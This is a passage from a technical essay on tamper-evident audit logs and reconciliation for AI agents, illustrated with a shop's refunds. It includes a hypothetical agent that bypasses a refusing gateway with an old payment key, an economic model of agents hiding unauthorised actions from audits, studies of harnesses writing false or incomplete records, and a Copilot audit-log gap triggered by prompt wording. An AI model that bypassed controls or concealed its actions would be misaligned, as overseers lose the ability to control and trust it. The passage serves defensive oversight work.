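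Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging in the same test. The difference is small, and the added time is far less than the 5 milliseconds assumed earlier for an fsync. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because closing a batch involves signing a blockchain transaction, but a production system could do that in the background.

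Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor needs in 100 transactions on a test network, but assumed the prices. On the cheaper network, the shop's 40 batches a day would cost about 9 cents. But each batch takes the shop 36 minutes to fill, and an intruder could rewrite those records before they are anchored. Anchoring once a minute there, however few records there are, would cost about $3.30 a day.

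The evaluation used a mostly synthetic workload, with only 38 events from real coding agents, and included no comparison with signed digests or timestamps. If the blockchain is unreachable, actions continue without anchors, so the anchoring is fail-open. An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose, and only someone who watches the schedule would notice. Completeness is explicitly not a goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot detect an event that somebody suppressed within a batch.

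Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, without a blockchain. They note that companies that already agree on an outside party may find a timestamping authority cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. I think the shop is one of these companies, and it could email each chain head to its accountant.

### Who signs

If the gateway signs the records, the agent can't forge one, but the company that runs the gateway can. This is acceptable when the company is investigating its own agents, but it is a problem when a customer claims that the company never sent a refund, because the company controls the key that signs its evidence.

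Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, surveys several systems that issue signed receipts for agents' actions and finds that most keep the key on the operator's side:

| System | Who signs | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Passport System | The agent | The agent or its operator |
| Agent Receipts | The agent platform | The operator |
| Pipelock | A separate process beside the agent | The operator |
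| AgentROA | The gateway for outgoing calls | The operator |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | The service |

Sello is Figuera's own protocol. Its receipts come from a party that saw the request arrive and has less reason to protect the agent. For the refund on order 4417, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the payment service with an authorization token. The token contains the shop's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from replacing that key.
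2. The payment service checks the token and pays the $120.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the result, and fingerprints of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs the encrypted version, and submits it to a public append-only log.
5. The shop later searches the log for the token's fingerprint, checks the signature, and decrypts the receipt.

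The receipt contains only a fingerprint of the request, so the shop must keep a copy of the request to show that the amount was $120. The gateway's record gives the reason the shop allowed the refund, and the receipt shows that the payment service received the request and what the service reported.

Figuera claims that none of the other systems has receiver-side signing, but the paper's own description of the Signet project contradicts this. Since version 0.4, Signet's tool server has held its own key and signed its responses. Signet lacks Sello's public log and encryption to a separate owner's key.

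The evaluation measures only speed and receipt size, and the security analysis is informal. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log in the same process, so the times exclude network delay.

The largest obstacle is getting services to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A payment service gains nothing by issuing receipts and would give its customers signed evidence to use against it. Figuera suggests that regulation, payment protocols or customers' willingness to pay could change this. Until then, a missing receipt proves nothing, because the service may never issue any. Even if every service took part, a service could sign a false receipt, and a log operator could return ten of the shop's receipts and withhold ten more.

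Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but anyone who reads the public log can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. A competitor could count the calls made to a payment service with one token and perhaps guess the volume of refunds. Anyone who obtains a token can find all its receipts, though not read them. Issuing a new token for each task would limit both problems. If the shop loses its private key, it can no longer read its old receipts.

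Agent Flight Recorder publishes less, since only the roots leave the company. It can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. That restriction depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

### Signatures and repeated delivery

A signature does not help the sink recognise a replay. When the relay sends event a7f1 a second time, the copy has the same content and valid signature, so the sink still has to check the event ID. The signature must cover that ID. If it covered only the refund's order and amount, someone could attach a new ID to a captured event, and the sink would accept a second refund record with a valid signature.

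The gateway should sign before the first send and store the signature in the outbox. If the relay signed on every send instead, it would usually add a new signing time, and some signature schemes, including the common form of ECDSA, use a new random number for each signature. Two copies of a7f1 would then contain different bytes, and a sink that fingerprints the whole message would raise a false alarm. With one stored signature, every copy is identical, and the relay never needs the private key.

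Sello has this problem with its receipts, because a service that reissues a receipt encrypts it with fresh randomness. Figuera therefore treats two receipts as one event if they agree on the signing key, the token, the type of action, the fingerprints of the request and reply, and the time to the second. As a result, two identical calls in the same second count as one event if they get the same reply, and a receipt reissued with a later time counts as a new event. The format allows extra fields, so a payment service could avoid both errors by adding its refund number.

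Chaining creates a more lasting problem. Suppose the sink adds every arrival to its chain, and record 1 of the toy example arrives again after record 2:

| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 on order 4417 | 0 | 371 |
| 2 | $45 on order 4420 | 371 | 902 |
| 3 | $120 on order 4417, again | 902 | 685 |
| 4 | $80 on order 4431 | 685 | 168 |

The sink then publishes the head 168. If an administrator later removes the copy, the chain has three entries and the head 687. A witness who holds "4 records, head 168" can't distinguish this cleanup from an attempt to hide a second refund. The copy therefore has to stay, and the sink can at most append a signed note that entry 3 repeats entry 1, so that reports can omit entry 3.

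These points lead to a safe order of steps:

1. The gateway assigns the event its identity.
2. It signs the event, including the identity.
3. It commits the signed bytes to its outbox. For an intent record, only then may the action run.
4. The relay sends those bytes, unchanged on every attempt.
5. The sink checks the signature and then the identity. It confirms a repeat without storing it.
6. It stores a new event and adds it to the chain in a single transaction, and then confirms it.
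7. It publishes the head at regular intervals.

In step 5, the sink checks the signature first so that a forged event can't take a real event's ID. Step 6 needs a single transaction because otherwise the sink could crash after storing an event but before adding it to the chain. It would then discard the relay's next copy as a repeat, and the event would never enter the chain.

Each new entry needs the current head, so several copies of a sink have to take turns adding entries. This need not slow a sink that uses group commit much, because it can chain a whole group in one turn. The gateway can also chain its own records before signing them. Every copy of a record then contains the same previous fingerprint, and the sink can detect a missing record as soon as a later one arrives. The gateway must compute this link inside the transaction in step 3, or a rollback will leave a record pointing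 to a predecessor that doesn't exist.

### Keeping and changing the key

The private key must be out of the agent's reach, so it should not be in a file on the machine where the agent runs shell commands. The gateway can keep the key in a separate signing service or in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. Such a device prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who controls the gateway can still use it to sign false records. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following earlier work by Schneier and Kelsey, also accept that once an intruder fully controls the machine, nobody can trust the new entries and the system can protect only the old ones.

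Keys also have to change from time to time. In Figuera's scheme, each signature identifies its key, and a signed registry lists the public keys. Old keys stay in the registry when new ones are added, so old receipts remain verifiable. The shop's sink also needs the old public keys, because events the gateway signed before a key change may still be waiting in the outbox.

A stolen key is harder to deal with. Suppose an intruder steals a payment service's key on 3 March and the service discovers the theft on 10 March. The intruder can put any date on a forged receipt, so the service can't use that date to decide which receipts to trust. Figuera uses the time the public log accepted the receipt. If the service revokes the key as of 10 March, a receipt that reaches the log on 12 March fails even if it is dated February.

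Forgeries that entered the log between 3 and 10 March still pass. Backdating the revocation to 3 March would reject them, but it would also reject every genuine receipt from that week, which someone would then have to check against other evidence. The registry may also be up to 24 hours out of date when an owner consults it, so an owner could accept a forgery for a day after the revocation.

The shop's audit store can apply the same rule, using the times when outsiders received its heads. A person needs to review any events still in the outbox when a key is stolen, because the sink can't tell them from forgeries by their signatures.

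### Auditing an agent that can hide evidence

Nobody reads every record, so much of a protected log's value depends on whether occasional audits deter misconduct. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this in an October 2026 working paper. According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider in their model sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect the agent. The agent can either stay within its authority or take an unauthorised action and spend effort concealing it.

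In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did. If auditors find fewer violations, agents may therefore be committing fewer or hiding them better. Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model, but only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective.

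A calculation much simpler than their model shows why the first condition matters so much. Suppose an unauthorised action is worth *g* to the agent, the provider audits a fraction *q* of actions, the evidence survives with probability *s*, and a discovered violation costs the agent *P*. The agent gains nothing on average from the violation if

*q* × *s* × *P* ≥ *g*.

If the provider audits 1% of actions and the evidence always survives, a penalty of 100 times the gain is enough. If the evidence survives half the time, the penalty must be 200 times the gain. If the agent can always erase the evidence, *s* is zero and no penalty is enough. Signing and anchoring raise *s* for records the gateway has already written, but they don't help with actions that bypassed the gateway.

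The result is theoretical. Gans and Holden did not test it on deployed agents, and a real agent may not weigh gains against penalties in this way. They also consider an agent that earns credit only for completing a task it cannot complete. If the worst penalty is losing that credit, the agent has nothing to lose by trying an unauthorised route. A fail-closed gateway creates this situation whenever it refuses a refund, so an agent trained to value only completed refunds has a reason to look for a way around it. Gans and Holden suggest rewarding the agent for recognising that it should stop.

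## Reconciliation: checking the records against what happened

Suppose the gateway refuses a $120 refund on order 4417. The agent then finds an old key for the payment service in a configuration file and requests the refund from its shell. The customer gets the money, and fail-closed logging can't block the call because it never reaches the gateway. The outbox has no row to deliver, and the hash chain still verifies because no record in it has changed. A developer can also cause an unrecorded refund by mistake, for example by adding a second refund function for gift cards and leaving out the line that writes the audit record.

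In both cases, the payment service's books contain the refund. Reconciliation matches the audit records one by one with independent evidence of this kind. It checks that every effect has a record, which finds gaps, and that every record of success has an effect, which finds phantoms. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls these two properties completeness and occurrence, terms it takes from the auditing standard ISA 315.

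### Why equal totals are not enough

The quickest check is to compare totals. Suppose the payment service lists 1,000 refunds for last month, and the audit log holds 1,000 records of successful refunds. The totals agree, yet six entries are wrong:

| | Payment service's list | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that have a record | 997 | 997 |
| Refunds without a record | 3 | 0 |
| Second records of refunds already counted | 0 | 3 |
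| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the three unrecorded refunds and the three that were recorded twice were all for $120, the dollar totals agree as well. In general, if the log lacks *g* refunds and contains *d* surplus copies and *p* phantoms, then

records − refunds = *d* + *p* − *g*.

A difference of zero can mean that there are no errors or that the errors cancel.

Removing the duplicates first exposes the problem here, since it leaves 997 records for 1,000 refunds. But if the log held three phantoms instead of three duplicates, deduplication would still leave 1,000 records, because each phantom has its own event identity.

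### Matching refunds and records

The shop can run a small program once a day, here called the reconciler, that does the following:

1. It picks a day that is closed on both sides. The payment service must have finished listing that day's refunds, and the oldest unsent row in every gateway's outbox must be newer than the end of the day.
2. It fetches all of that day's refunds on the shop's account directly from the payment service, and the audit records from the day before to the day after.
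3. It removes repeated audit events by event identity.
4. It joins each refund to the outcome record with the same refund number. If there is none, it uses the refund's idempotency key to find the operation ID and the intent record.
5. It compares the order, amount and currency in each pair.
6. It then works from the other side, taking every success record from that day and looking for its refund, again with a day's margin.
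7. It classifies whatever has no partner and keeps those items open for the next run.

Step 2 has to cover the whole account. If the reconciler fetched only the refunds requested with the gateway's current key, it would miss the one the agent made with the old key.

The margin of a day prevents false alarms around midnight. If the payment service pays at 23:59:59 on Monday and the gateway writes the outcome record three seconds later, a reconciler that cuts both lists at midnight reports a gap on Monday and a phantom on Tuesday. Mismatched time zones cause more false alarms. If the payment service dates refunds in UTC and the log uses New York time, every summer refund between 8 p.m. and midnight in New York has different dates in the two lists.

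When the payment service recognises a retry, there are two outcome records with the same refund number. Their event IDs differ, so step 3 keeps both, and the reconciler should count them as one refund.

The remainder falls into these classes:

| Payment service's list | Audit log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | Nothing | A call that bypassed the gateway, code that never wrote a record, or a refund by a person |
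| A refund | An intent, or an outcome marked "unknown" | A crash or a lost reply |
| A refund | An outcome marked "failed" | A late request, or an error that the gateway misread |
| A refund of a different amount | Success | A fault in the gateway, or an altered record |
| Two refunds | One operation | A retry without a key |
| Nothing | Success | A phantom, or a refund through an account the reconciler did not search |
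| Nothing | An intent, or an outcome marked "unknown" | Not yet settled |

An audit event can arrive after the day has closed, for instance from the outbox of a gateway that someone shut down and forgot. The next run then matches the event to the record that lacked one and marks the gap as resolved. The reconciler should keep its original finding next to the correction, because a gap that disappears after two days suggests a faulty relay.

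### Settling an intent with no outcome

To settle an intent that has no definite outcome, the reconciler searches the payment service's records for the operation's idempotency key:

| What it finds | Outcome record it adds |
|---|---|
| A refund with that key | Succeeded, with the refund number |
| A declined request with that key, and no later attempt | Failed, with the reason |
| Nothing, and no request can still take effect | Failed |
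| Nothing, but a request might still take effect | None, so the outcome stays unknown |
| No list for that period, because the service lost it or cannot supply it | None, so the outcome stays unknown |

The third row applies only after a wait equal to the payment service's documented limit on late requests plus the lag of its list. The wait runs from when the request was last sent, so a retry restarts it. With a limit of 24 hours and a lag of one hour, the reconciler can mark a request last sent at 14:02 on Monday as failed from 15:02 on Tuesday.

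An outcome must also stay unknown if the evidence could belong to more than one operation. Suppose the customer was owed $120 for each of two lamps, the payment service accepts no keys, and both requests timed out. If the list then shows one refund of $120, the shop knows that it paid once but not which operation succeeded. The reconciler can record that one of the two went through, but assigning the refund to the first operation because it was older would be a guess.

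Accountants may want to close old items after, say, 90 days. The shop can stop searching then, but it should record in the log that the search ended without an answer. Changing "unknown" to "failed" just because an item is old would create a false record.

The reconciler should write its findings as new outcome records under its own source name and cite the entry it relied on. Readers can then distinguish outcomes the gateway observed from those the reconciler inferred later. The reconciler should not have permission to pay refunds. If it could resend a request to settle a question, it would need the same controls as the agent.

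### What a mismatch proves

A refund without a record is a reason to investigate, but it may not prove that the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this problem with the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The records in the example are invented for teaching.

To make the claim checkable, the firm first has to fix the policy and its version, the emails and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The narrowed claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Three separate parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server stores approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. The decision rule has three possible results:

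- The records contradict the claim if they show one authenticated email that broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the period in question.
- They support the claim if there is evidence that they cover every email and each one met the policy.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

One email is enough to contradict the March claim. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation for it, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval. It is impossible to tell whether a second email was approved, because the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration.

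The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It records three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no approval for the fourth email, but the auditor can't say that the agent broke the policy, because nothing shows who sent it. A gateway record of which program had connected might settle the question.

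*Auditable Claims* also proves that the agent's own log can never support such a claim. In one possible history of March, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both approved. In another, it also sent *c* without approval and left *c* out of its log. The log is identical in both, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Signatures and a published chain head don't help, because both still match the shortened log. A record kept by someone outside the agent's control can distinguish the two histories, provided that *c* had to pass through it.

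The proof assumes that the outside writer is accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption is generous, so *Auditable Claims* still recommends matching in both directions to catch phantoms, which are records of actions that never happened.

### How well two-way matching works

Real agent software omits actions from its records and can be made to invent them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records kept by harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls and write down what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They made one harness write false records in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half, and its hash chain still verified every time.

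Their remedy was a separate ledger, written outside the harness, that recorded every message to and from the model, every process and every file change. The first check looked for ledger entries missing from the harness's record. The second looked for invented or changed entries in the record, which would have no match in the ledger. The main test used 84 runs of three coding harnesses. The researchers fixed the matching rules before the runs began, then altered one item in each of 66 records. Together, the checks reported 64 of the 66 alterations, and the second check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

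The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls, though all 19 looked complete.

Careful reading was not an adequate substitute for matching records against what happened. In an earlier set of 115 pairs of original and altered records, the language model with the fewest false alarms identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, three per record, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

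False alarms depend heavily on how well the rules cover legitimate exceptions. The checks flagged 37 of another 115 unaltered records when Dai and colleagues used only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Most of the 37 involved a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model and so never appears in that part of the ledger. The number fell to one with exceptions they added after reading the records. The shop should expect similar false alarms in its first weeks, when refunds by clerks and corrections by the payment service will look like gaps.

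In a final test, a language model given the rules tried to insert false entries without detection. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version allowed each ledger entry to match only once, and after a one-line repair it caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The three duplicates among the 1,000 refund records would also pass the looser check, because each matches a genuine refund.

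### Measuring coverage and fidelity

The results of a reconciliation can also serve as a measure of the log's quality. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures for this. The action coverage rate is

ACR = (relevant actions with at least one recorded field) / (all relevant actions).

Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions it covers:

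RF = (1/*n*) × Σ |*F*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ| / |*F*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of covered actions, *F*ᵢ is the set of fields someone needs to reconstruct action *i*, and *R*ᵢ is the set of fields the log holds about it.

In the refund example, the log covers 997 of 1,000 refunds, so ACR is 0.997. Suppose an accountant needs five fields: the order, the amount, the requester, the rule and the result. If every record lacks the order and the amount, RF is 3/5, or 0.6, and the log is of little use to the accountant even though it covers nearly every refund.

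The denominator of ACR has to come from outside the log, because a team that counted relevant actions in its own log would always get 1, however many were missing. Neither measure detects phantoms or duplicates, because both start from actions that happened. To detect phantoms, the shop also needs to measure the share of distinct success records that have a matching refund. This share is 997/997 in the example and would be 997/1,000 with three phantoms.

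Nian and colleagues do not report ACR or RF for any existing system, and rely on indirect evidence instead. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records. This is plausible, but a tool can accept unchecked input and still log every call correctly, so the scan does not show how many actions go unrecorded. For the delay a gateway adds, they use the 8.3 milliseconds measured for AEGIS.

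They also cite experiments on recovering evidence after the logs are lost. An auditor used a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text to identify which agent had written each token (a short piece of text), with 82% to 87% accuracy. The method works only if the signal was in place beforehand, and it can't recover a field that no surviving text contains, such as a refund number. The scanner, the gateway and the recovery method all come from the same researchers, who acknowledge this and call for independent replication.

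### The files that Copilot left out

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search and summarise a company's documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record of each exchange should refer to every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed for its answer. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a failure of this logging in July 2025. Zack Korman was testing a feature for Pistachio, a security-training company, when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without a matching entry in the audit log. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer.

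Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the audit log as empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. *Auditable Agents* would call the first a failure of coverage and the second a failure of fidelity. Either way, an employee could read a confidential file through Copilot, and an investigator searching the log for that file would find nothing.

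Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Microsoft told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers did not have to install anything, and its second was that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI company, had described the logging errors in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files.

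Fail-closed logging in Copilot would probably not have caught the flaw, because nothing in these accounts suggests that a write to the log failed. An outbox would have delivered the incomplete record, and a signature on it would have been valid. Comparing the number of Copilot exchanges with the number of records might not have helped either, if each exchange had an audit record and only the file names were missing.

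Customers needed a second list of reads to match against the records, but they had none. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log normally gets a file-access event. Pistachio notes that a read through Copilot appears only as a Copilot interaction, by design. So the record with the missing file name was the only one in the audit log that could have shown the read. It would be safer for the document store to write its own record, with the file's name, before releasing the contents to Copilot. This is also fail-closed logging, but it happens in the component that controls the data, so the wording of a request to Copilot doesn't affect it.

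### Testing with known actions

A test with a known action revealed the flaw. Korman knew which file he had asked about, so he could see that its entry was missing. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) applies the same method more systematically to Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent and performed actions that Microsoft documented as logged. They waited 24 hours for late events, then compared the log with their list of actions. The log was missing four kinds of event: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its logging settings, sharing and publishing.

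An intruder with editing rights could therefore have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the changed agent, all without leaving a record of the changes. The intruder could then have questioned the agent anonymously without creating an interaction record, because interaction records require a signed-in user.

Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, and a retest found all four events. In November, two were missing again, and by January one appeared only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. One successful test therefore doesn't show that a log will stay complete.

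If a fault drops an event in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When the event goes missing a fifth of the time, 14 tests have a 96% chance of detecting the fault. When the fault affects 3 refunds in 1,000, reaching 95% takes about 1,000 tests. Daily test actions are therefore good at finding events that are always or often missing, but finding rare losses requires matching the records against a full list of effects. The tests also need varied wording, since an ordinary request to Copilot produced a correct record.

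### When there is no independent evidence

Many effects have no equivalent of the payment service's books. To check an agent's deletions from a shared folder, the shop can compare last night's list of files with tonight's and look for a record of each deletion. This comparison shows that a file is missing but not who deleted it, and it misses any file that the agent created and deleted between the two lists.

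Reads are harder to check because they leave the data unchanged, so inspecting it later can't reveal them. The only evidence is whatever the system holding the data logged at the time. If it logged nothing, the shop can test its audit records with known reads, but it can't tell how many other reads took place.

If clerks and agents use the same account with the payment service, its records show each refund but not who made it. Every refund by a clerk then looks like a gap in the audit log, and staff soon learn to ignore gaps. Giving the gateway its own credential solves most of this. Clerks' refunds still need their own records to match against, because otherwise a refund that an agent makes with a clerk's credential will look like one of theirs. Even a complete match covers only the accounts the shop knows about. *Auditable Claims* lists an action that bypasses every recorded path as something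 no reconciliation can rule out.

Two sources can also agree because they share an error. For example, the shop's order table is not an independent check on the audit log if the gateway writes both. Dai and colleagues built a more difficult case, in which a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false result then appeared in both the record and the outside ledger of messages, so the two matched. The ledger of processes had separately stored each test program's exit code, which revealed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

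A similar problem arises with refunds when the payment service reports success for a transfer that the customer's bank later rejects. The gateway copies that report into its outcome record, and the payment service's list contains the same refund, so the reconciler finds a match. The shop would learn of the error only from its bank statement, if the money comes back, or from the customer.
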